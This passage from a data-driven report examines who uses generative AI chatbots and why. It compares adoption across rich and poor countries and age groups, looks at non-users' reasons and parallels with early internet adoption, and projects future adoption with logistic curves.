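The gap in use between the North and the South has grown by almost three percentage points, but the ratio has barely changed. Microsoft writes in its first-quarter report that adoption was growing "more than twice as fast" in the North as in the South. That is true in percentage points (2.8 against 1.3), but in relative terms use grew by 11 percent in the North and 9 percent in the South.

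OpenAI, by contrast, reports that ChatGPT has grown fastest in countries with low scores on the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure that combines income, schooling and life expectancy. The company's figures show only relative growth since July 2023.

A World Bank study of web traffic shows that both companies can be right. *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* (Liu, Huang and Wang, 2025) estimated the share of internet users in each group of countries who visited ChatGPT in a month.

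| Countries | April 2024 | April 2025 | Gain in points | Relative growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 17.27% | 24.28% | 7.01 | 41% |
| Upper-middle income | 4.21% | 5.80% | 1.59 | 38% |
| Lower-middle income | 3.92% | 4.67% | 0.75 | 19% |
| Low income | 0.26% | 0.68% | 0.42 | 161% |

ChatGPT use grew about four times as fast, in relative terms, in low-income countries as in high-income ones. The usage rate in high-income countries went from 66 times the rate in low-income countries to 36 times, yet the gap widened from 17.0 to 23.6 percentage points. Growing four times as fast would have narrowed that gap only if the rate in low-income countries had been more than a quarter of the rate in high-income ones, and even after the growth it was about a thirty-sixth.

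Thailand is a less extreme case. Microsoft estimates that its rate rose 36 percent between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, one of the fastest increases in the world, but a gain of only about three percentage points. By the second quarter the rate had reached 13.4 percent, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026).

Lower-middle-income countries, which include India, Nigeria and Pakistan, don't fit the idea that poorer countries are catching up. In the World Bank data, the share of their internet users who use ChatGPT grew by only 19 percent. The number of ChatGPT users there grew by 37 percent, which implies that the number of internet users rose by about 15 percent in a year. That seems too fast to be entirely real, and revisions to internet statistics may account for some of it. Even the 37 percent growth in users was slower than the 43 percent in high-income countries. OpenAI's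 figures could differ from the World Bank's because they cover a longer period, or because they include people who use only the phone app, whom a study of web traffic largely misses.

The figure for upper-middle-income countries is also misleadingly low because the group includes China, where OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT. China has about 1.1 billion of the group's roughly 2.2 billion internet users, so the rate in the rest of the group is probably about 11 or 12 percent, twice the published figure. Many people in China use local chatbots instead, such as Doubao and DeepSeek. DeepSeek also has users in many other countries. Middle-income countries accounted for 56 percent of its traffic in April 2025, compared with about 43 percent of ChatGPT's.

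### How much does internet access explain?

Microsoft estimates that 90.1 percent of people in the Global North have internet access, compared with 65.7 percent in the Global South. Dividing its estimates of AI use by these shares gives about 31 AI users for every 100 internet users in the North and 23 in the South. If the South had the North's internet access and its internet users kept using AI at their current rate, 21 percent of its working-age population would use AI instead of 15.4 percent, which would close nearly half of the gap with the North.

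But this result partly comes from Microsoft's method, which uses internet access to scale up what Microsoft observes on Windows computers. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) adds that Microsoft assigns a regional average to some countries with too little data. In poorer countries, people with a Windows computer are likely to be richer and better educated than people who go online only by phone. If Microsoft's adjustments don't fully allow for this, its estimates for the South are too high.

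The World Bank data suggest that internet access explains much less of the gap. Among internet users, people in high-income countries were still about five times as likely to visit ChatGPT as those in lower-middle-income countries. But these data probably err in the opposite direction and overstate the gap, because they undercount people who use only an app, who are likely to be more common where few people own computers. The true gap among internet users therefore probably lies between the two estimates.

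Liu and colleagues also ran a regression across 148 countries and found that richer countries gained more ChatGPT users per person than poorer ones with similar internet access and broadband speed. Their coefficient implies that a country with twice the income per person gained about 50 percent more users per person. They describe this as a link between income and growth, but they measured growth as the number of users added per person. Richer countries started with more users per person, so they would have added more even if the number of users had grown by the same percentage everywhere.

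Once people in poorer countries start using ChatGPT, they use it at least as often as people in richer ones. In April 2025, the average user visited about eight times a month in high- and middle-income countries and 12 times in low-income ones. Visits were longest in low-income countries, at over 20 minutes on average. Liu and colleagues suggest that only highly motivated people overcome the obstacles to using ChatGPT in these countries, and that it may replace tutors or professional advice that users can't afford. Some may also ask questions for people who have no access.

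### Language and the cost of a phone

Language seems to affect adoption even in rich countries. South Korea and Japan have high incomes and good internet access, but Japan in particular has ranked well below many poorer countries in AI use. Between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, the rate of use rose by 43 percent in South Korea and 34 percent in Japan. Microsoft attributes much of the increase to AI models' better performance in Korean and Japanese. On a test of general knowledge, an OpenAI model from 2023 scored 70 percent in English and 50 percent in Japanese, while a 2024 model scored 89 percent in English and 80 percent in Japanese.

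The only evidence for this explanation is that the timing fits, and newer models also improved in other ways. The United Arab Emirates gained nearly as many percentage points as South Korea in early 2026, without a similar breakthrough in language. Better Korean also doesn't help speakers of the many African languages with little text online. The multilingual test that Microsoft cites covers 14 languages, including Swahili and Yoruba, but a good average can hide weak results in some of them.

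A free chatbot still requires a device. The World Bank defines a low-income country as one where average income is below roughly $1,150 per person a year, or about $22 a week. A $50 smartphone costs more than two weeks' average income there, and data costs extra.

Chatbots may cost less in data charges than the rest of the internet. In the study of teachers in Sierra Leone, a typical web page used about 3,000 times as much data as a chatbot's reply, and the researchers estimated that asking a chatbot was 87 percent cheaper than searching the web. These figures apply to short text answers, and generating images or talking to the chatbot aloud would use more data.

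### What people in poorer countries use ChatGPT for

For a paper also called *How People Use ChatGPT*, Shreyasi Roy Chowdhury and Kiran Garimella obtained the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. The paper covers about 203,000 conversations between December 2022 and February 2026. They recruited and paid the participants through Clickworker, a website for online odd jobs, and used AI models to sort the conversations by topic and purpose.

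Personal matters accounted for 55 to 64 percent of conversations in each country, and work and coursework each made up about a fifth. Health was the most common topic in India and Brazil, at 8.0 and 9.2 percent of conversations, while in Pakistan it was translation between Urdu and English, at 7.2 percent. People who used ChatGPT for work often wanted help finding a job. CVs and job applications were the largest work topic in India, and career advice and job searches were the largest in Nigeria.

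These uses weaken the argument that chatbots have little to offer people without desk jobs. Someone who can't easily afford a doctor may have more reason than a richer person to ask a chatbot about a symptom, though the study didn't measure whether the answers were correct. Chatbots can also translate English-language information for people who struggle to read English.

But the participants already used ChatGPT and were comfortable enough online to find paid work there, so they can't represent ordinary people in their countries, let alone those who have never tried a chatbot. The sample probably also overrepresents people interested in earning money online, which was a common topic in India, Brazil and Pakistan.

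### Who pays for the better versions

Paid plans can't directly explain why richer people are more likely to use chatbots at all, because surveys also count people who use the free versions. But paid plans can create a second gap, giving people who buy them better chatbots and higher usage limits. ChatGPT Plus costs $20 a month in the United States, or $240 a year. That is about 0.15 percent of income for a family earning $155,600, and 1.2 percent for one earning $20,000.

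In the four-country sample, the difference between countries was stark.

| Country | Participants | With ChatGPT Plus | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 557 | 116 | 20.8% |
| Brazil | 246 | 14 | 5.7% |
| Pakistan | 206 | 3 | 1.5% |
| Nigeria | 243 | 1 | 0.4% |

At $20 a month, Plus would cost a typical person in Nigeria or Pakistan more than a tenth of their income. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella estimate that $20 is 2 to 5 percent of median monthly income in the two countries, but that would put median income at $400 to $1,000 a month. That can't be right, since economic output per person is well under $200 a month in both.

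Income doesn't explain why India had so many subscribers, because Indians are not much richer than Pakistanis. OpenAI's pricing may be part of the reason. In August 2025 it introduced Go, a cheaper plan, in India for 399 rupees (less than $5) a month. That November, just before the researchers began collecting data, it started giving new Go subscribers in India a free year. The study classified accounts as either free or Plus, so it may have counted some Go subscribers as Plus.

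ChatGPT Plus users had longer conversations than free users, with an average of 17.3 turns compared with 12.5. A paid plan allows more use, but people who want to use ChatGPT heavily are also more likely to pay for it, so the comparison can't show how much poorer users lose by staying on the free version.

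## Who still does not use chatbots, and how much further can adoption go?

In February 2026, 51 percent of American adults did not use chatbots, and use differed more by age than by income or gender. Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026) reports that 66 percent of adults under 30 used chatbots, compared with 23 percent of those 65 and over. Across OECD countries, the age gap in generative AI use was 53.6 percentage points in 2025, more than twice the gap by income or education.

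Nearly four in ten non-users, however, are under 50, according to an estimate based on the age mix of the American population. Pew Research Center's *Why don’t people use chatbots?* (2026) reports that 54 percent of White, 51 percent of Black and 50 percent of Hispanic adults don't use chatbots, compared with 29 percent of Asian adults. Gottfried and colleagues found that Asian adults still stood out after adjusting for gender, age, income and education, though the figures for Asian adults represent only those who speak English. Nearly equal shares of Republicans (49 percent) and Democrats (50 percent) use chatbots.

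Some older people don't know about chatbots. Thirty percent of those 65 and over had heard nothing about them, compared with 5 percent of adults under 30. If older people had been as aware of chatbots as adults under 30, and those who knew of them had been no more likely to use them than before, about 31 percent of older people would have used them. That would close only eight points of the 43-point gap in use between the two groups.

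Retirement may matter too. Only 12.5 percent of retired and other inactive people in OECD countries used generative AI in 2025. An OECD spokesperson told CX Network, a trade publication, that older adults who still work will encounter these tools through their jobs, while others may have fewer opportunities. But unemployed people don't encounter them at work either, and they used AI at nearly three times the rate of retired and inactive people. Besides being younger, unemployed people have job applications to write, so having a use for a chatbot probably matters as well.

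### Are older people catching up?

Americans in their thirties and forties have nearly caught up with those under 30 in chatbot use. The table shows the share of each age group who told Pew Research Center they used them.

| Age | August 2024 | February 2026 | Gain in points | 2026 rate divided by 2024 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 55% | 66% | 11 | 1.2 |
| 30–49 | 41% | 61% | 20 | 1.5 |
| 50–64 | 25% | 42% | 17 | 1.7 |
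| 65 and over | 12% | 23% | 11 | 1.9 |

Use nearly doubled in the oldest group, but the gap between the oldest and youngest groups was 43 percentage points in both surveys. The increase among the oldest may be overestimated, because Pew's 2024 filter question about awareness may have excluded more users among older people than among younger ones.

OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people over 35 sent a growing share of ChatGPT messages in almost every country over the previous year, with increases of more than 10 percentage points in France and Czechia. These figures cover only people who gave their age. They also count messages, so the share could have risen because younger people moved to other chatbots. In the United States, Pew's results make it more likely that older people joined.

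The *AI Adoption Report* (2026), from the research organisation NORC, describes the age gap as narrowing, but its figures only partly support this. Between April and November 2025, the share using AI in their personal lives rose from 50 to 66 percent among people aged 45 to 59, level with those aged 30 to 44. Among people 60 and over, it rose from 36 to 50 percent. Among adults under 30, it rose more, from 54 to 73 percent, so the gap between the youngest and oldest groups widened from 18 points to 23. NORC surveyed only about 1,100 to 1,250 people each time, so its figures for single age groups could easily be wrong by several points.

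### Why non-users stay away

Pew asked 2,502 non-users about five possible reasons for not using chatbots. The share who called each one a major reason was 60 percent for lack of interest, 54 percent for concern about their personal information, 45 percent for distrust of the answers, 29 percent for not knowing how to use chatbots, and 3 percent for concern that other people might judge them.

Giving people access doesn't remove these objections. In a Gallup study described by Fortune (2026), 46% of workers who didn't use the AI tools their employers provided said they preferred to keep working as they did now. One lawyer told Fortune that AI made things up when she tried it for legal research, even when the tool was built for legal work. Unlike a lack of interest, her objection could go away if the tools became more accurate.

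Pew Research Center found that 67 percent of non-users thought they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next 12 months, including 40 percent who said "not at all likely". Another 16 percent said they were somewhat likely to, 5 percent said very or extremely likely, and 12 percent weren't sure.

If everyone who was at least somewhat likely to start did so, use would rise by about 11 points, to 60 percent of adults. That is close to the recent pace, since Pew's figures rose by 16 points in the 18 months to February 2026, or about 11 points a year. If only the 5 percent of non-users who felt confident of starting did so, use would rise by less than three points. Taken at face value, these answers imply that adoption will slow unless nearly all of those who were only somewhat likely to start do so. But the history of the internet shows that people are not very good at predicting which technologies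 they will adopt.

### What happened to people who stayed offline?

People gave similar reasons for avoiding the early internet. Pew Research Center's *The Ever-Shifting Internet Population* (2003) covers a survey from spring 2002, when 42 percent of American adults were offline. The table compares the major reasons those adults gave with the reasons people give for not using chatbots.

| Major reason | Not online, 2002 | No chatbot use, 2026 |
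|---|---|---|
| No interest, need or desire | 52% | 60% |
| Online crime and pornography (2002); use of personal information (2026) | 43% | 54% |
| Inaccurate answers | – | 45% |
| Cost | 30% | – |
| Lack of time | 29% | – |
| Too complicated (2002); don't know how (2026) | 27% | 29% |

People sometimes lacked interest in the internet because they knew little about it. One participant in Pew's focus groups had avoided it because she thought it was only for businesses. Another woman had bought a computer, which she called "The Monster in the Basement", and was too intimidated to touch it for more than a year.

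*Who's Not Online* (Lenhart, 2000) reported that 57 percent of Americans without internet access did not plan to get it, including 32 percent who said they definitely would not. Two years later, 56 percent of non-users still thought they would never go online. Internet use had stayed between 57 and 61 percent of adults since October 2001, and Pew Research Center wondered whether adoption had peaked.

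According to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Use of Internet, Broadband in 2026* (2026), internet use among Americans rose from 61 percent in 2003 to 74 percent in 2007, 84 percent in 2013 and 97 percent in 2026. Lenhart correctly expected growth to slow. She also thought the internet might match the telephone's 94 percent "perhaps in a generation", and by 2026 it had passed that figure.

Many of the holdouts must have died without going online, since 41 percent of those who said in 2002 that they never would were over 65. Following one generation gives a better idea of how many changed their minds. In 2000, 39 percent of people aged 30 to 49 were offline. By 2026 they were between 56 and 75, and only 2 percent of Americans aged 50 to 64 and 11 percent of those 65 and over were offline. Even if 11 percent of that generation were still offline, about seven in ten of its holdouts had gone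 online.

Older holdouts were slower to change. In 2000, 54 percent of people aged 50 to 64 were offline. By 2015 that group was aged 65 to 79, and 37 percent of all people aged 65 and over were still offline. This implies at least three in ten of the holdouts had gone online within 15 years, though the true share could be a good deal higher because the 37 percent includes people over 80. Neither calculation adjusts for the longer lives of richer people, who were more likely to be online.

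The people who remained offline longest often found the internet hard to use. Pew Research Center (2013) found that 15 percent of adults were offline. Of these, 34 percent thought the internet wasn't relevant to them, and 32 percent gave reasons related to difficulty, such as frustration or being physically unable to go online.

The internet's growth may be too optimistic a guide to how much further chatbots can spread. Cost kept many people offline in 2002, and cheaper connections and smartphones later removed much of that barrier. Chatbots are already free, so a similar fall in price can't bring in the remaining non-users. Further growth will have to come from products that more people trust or find useful, and from a generation that already uses chatbots gradually replacing older non-users.

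### Using AI while disliking it

Chatbot use has risen even though more Americans expect AI to harm society than to help it. Gottfried and colleagues found that 40 percent expected AI to affect society negatively over the next 20 years, while 16 percent expected a positive effect and 31 percent an equal mix. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31 percent in 2025 to 39 percent in 2026, almost back to its 2023 level of 40 percent. Among adults under 30, it rose from 36 to 47 percent.

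Adults under 30 are the age group most likely to use chatbots and also the most likely to think AI does harm. People can believe AI is bad for society and still find it useful for a particular task. Gallup found that 79 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. A job seeker who shares this fear won't save any jobs by writing a cover letter without a chatbot, and may lose out to applicants who use one.

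Frequent use may also have grown while opinion worsened. Edelman (2026), in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*, reported that the share of adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8 percent in March 2026 to 19 percent in August, based on polls by the research group Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos. A jump that large in five months seems doubtful, and the RPS found that the share of work hours assisted by AI fell from 6.3 percent in spring to 5.3 percent in August.

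Dislike of AI could still slow adoption. In NORC's November 2025 survey, 65 percent of people who had never used AI in their personal lives expected it to make society worse, compared with 31 percent of daily users. Combining these answers with the size of each group shows that about 55 percent of pessimists used AI, compared with 80 percent of optimists. If pessimists had used it at the optimists' rate, overall use would have been about 14 percentage points higher.

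The true effect of dislike is probably well below fourteen points, because people who find AI useful may become more optimistic about it, and because optimists tend to differ from pessimists in other ways, such as education. Dislike also seems to affect how often people use AI more than whether they use it at all. Among occasional users, 63 percent expected AI to make society worse, almost the same share as among people who had never used it.

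Distrust of the answers may be a bigger obstacle to starting. Only 20 percent of people who had never used AI had some or a lot of trust in the information it provides, compared with 56 percent of occasional users and 80 percent of daily users. Here too, some of the trust must come from using AI.

### Two curves through the same data

In the RPS, 44.6 percent of working-age adults used generative AI in the third quarter of 2024, and 61.8 percent did in the second quarter of 2026. A logistic curve with a ceiling of either 75 percent or 100 percent can pass through both points.

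If the adoption rate p follows a logistic curve with ceiling K, then ln(p / (K − p)), where ln is the natural logarithm, increases by the growth rate r every year. Adoption rose from 44.6 to 61.8 percent in 1.75 years. If the ceiling is 100 percent, the logarithm rose from ln(44.6 / 55.4), or −0.22, to ln(61.8 / 38.2), or 0.48. Dividing the increase of 0.70 by 1.75 years gives a growth rate of 0.40. If the ceiling is 75 percent, the logarithm rose from ln(44.6 / 30.4), or 0.38, to ln(61.8 / 13.2), or 1.54, and the growth rate is 0.66.

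| Date | RPS | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 44.6% | 44.6% | 44.6% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 54.5% | 54.5% | 55.5% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 61.8% | 61.8% | 61.8% |
| August 2026 | 60.8% | 64.1% | 63.5% |
| Second quarter of 2027 | | 70.6% | 67.5% |
| Second quarter of 2028 | | 78.2% | 71.0% |
| Second quarter of 2029 | | 84.2% | 72.9% |

In the period between the two surveys used to fit them, the curves never differ by more than one percentage point, less than the survey's margin of error of about 1.4 points. Three years after the spring 2026 survey, they differ by 11 points.

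The August 2026 figure comes from Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which publishes the latest RPS results. It is lower than either curve predicts and a point below the previous quarter. Use at work fell more, from 45.2 to 40.5 percent of employed adults. Overall use rose 6.3 points from August 2025 to August 2026, after rising 9.9 points the year before. Comparing August with August avoids any seasonal effect. This could be the start of a slowdown, or the spring figure may have been too high.

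That one survey changes which ceiling looks more plausible. When the curves pass through the spring 2026 result, the curve with a 100 percent ceiling fits the six readings in between better, missing them by an average of 0.9 points, compared with 1.6 for the curve with a 75 percent ceiling. When the curves end at the August result instead, the 75 percent curve fits better, with an average miss of 0.9 points compared with 1.3. Ending at the August result also lowers the 100 percent curve's projection for spring 2029 from 84 to 79 percent.

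From this level, some technologies have spread to almost everyone and others have stopped short. Internet use was 61 percent in 2003 and eventually became nearly universal. Home broadband reached 62 percent of adults in 2009 but has stayed between 77 and 80 percent since 2021. That difference isn't surprising, since broadband has a monthly fee and some people make do with a phone. Chatbots are closer to the internet in price, but it isn't yet clear that they are as hard to do without.

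Neither curve describes all adults, because the RPS excludes people over 64, who use chatbots least. The ceiling also depends on what counts as use. *New CCIA Study Finds Three in Four Americans Have Used Generative AI* (Wham, 2026), from a trade association for technology companies, reports that 75 percent of adults had used generative AI at least once by November 2026, up from 45 percent two years earlier, and that 30 percent used it every day. *AI Usage in America* (SSRS, 2026) found that 65 percent of adults in May had used an AI platform in the past week, well above the 49 percent who had told Pew three months earlier that they ever used a chatbot. Regular use could stay below a ceiling of 75 percent even if nearly everyone had tried AI at some point.

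### AI that people don't choose to use

Counting AI built into search engines and phones would raise the adoption rate most among older people. Thirty-eight percent of Americans 65 and over read the AI summaries above search results, while 23 percent use chatbots, so at least 15 percent read the summaries without using a chatbot. That minimum is 17 percent among those aged 50 to 64, but only 6 or 7 percent among younger adults, most of whom already use chatbots.

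Some readers may not realise that AI wrote the summaries. In Pew's survey, 14 percent of people 65 and over weren't sure whether they read them. In surveys about "AI" in general, reported use may therefore approach 100 percent without any increase in deliberate chatbot use.

Built-in AI could raise or lower chatbot use. Someone who finds AI search summaries helpful may become curious enough to try a chatbot. But if the search page already answers their questions, they have less reason to open one, so chatbot adoption could level off lower than it otherwise would have.

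AI agents, which carry out tasks through a person's own accounts, might attract people who have no interest in talking to a machine. A retired person who sees no point in ChatGPT might like a program that reschedules a medical appointment and lets the relative driving them know. In the threshold model, an agent that saves an hour of phone calls has a much higher expected benefit than a chatbot that only explains how to reschedule.

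However, an agent needs access to email, calendars or payment details, and more than half of non-users already cite concern about their personal information as a major reason to stay away. An agent's mistakes can also go beyond misleading someone, for example by cancelling the wrong appointment or spending money. Agents therefore seem likely to appeal first to people who already use and trust chatbots, which would increase those people's use of AI without adding many new users.

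Some people may benefit from an agent that someone else operates. In 2002, 20 percent of Americans who didn't use the internet lived with someone who went online from home, and some had relatives send email or look things up for them. One business owner had his wife print out his messages. If a daughter's agent now manages her father's appointments, a survey would probably count only her as a user.
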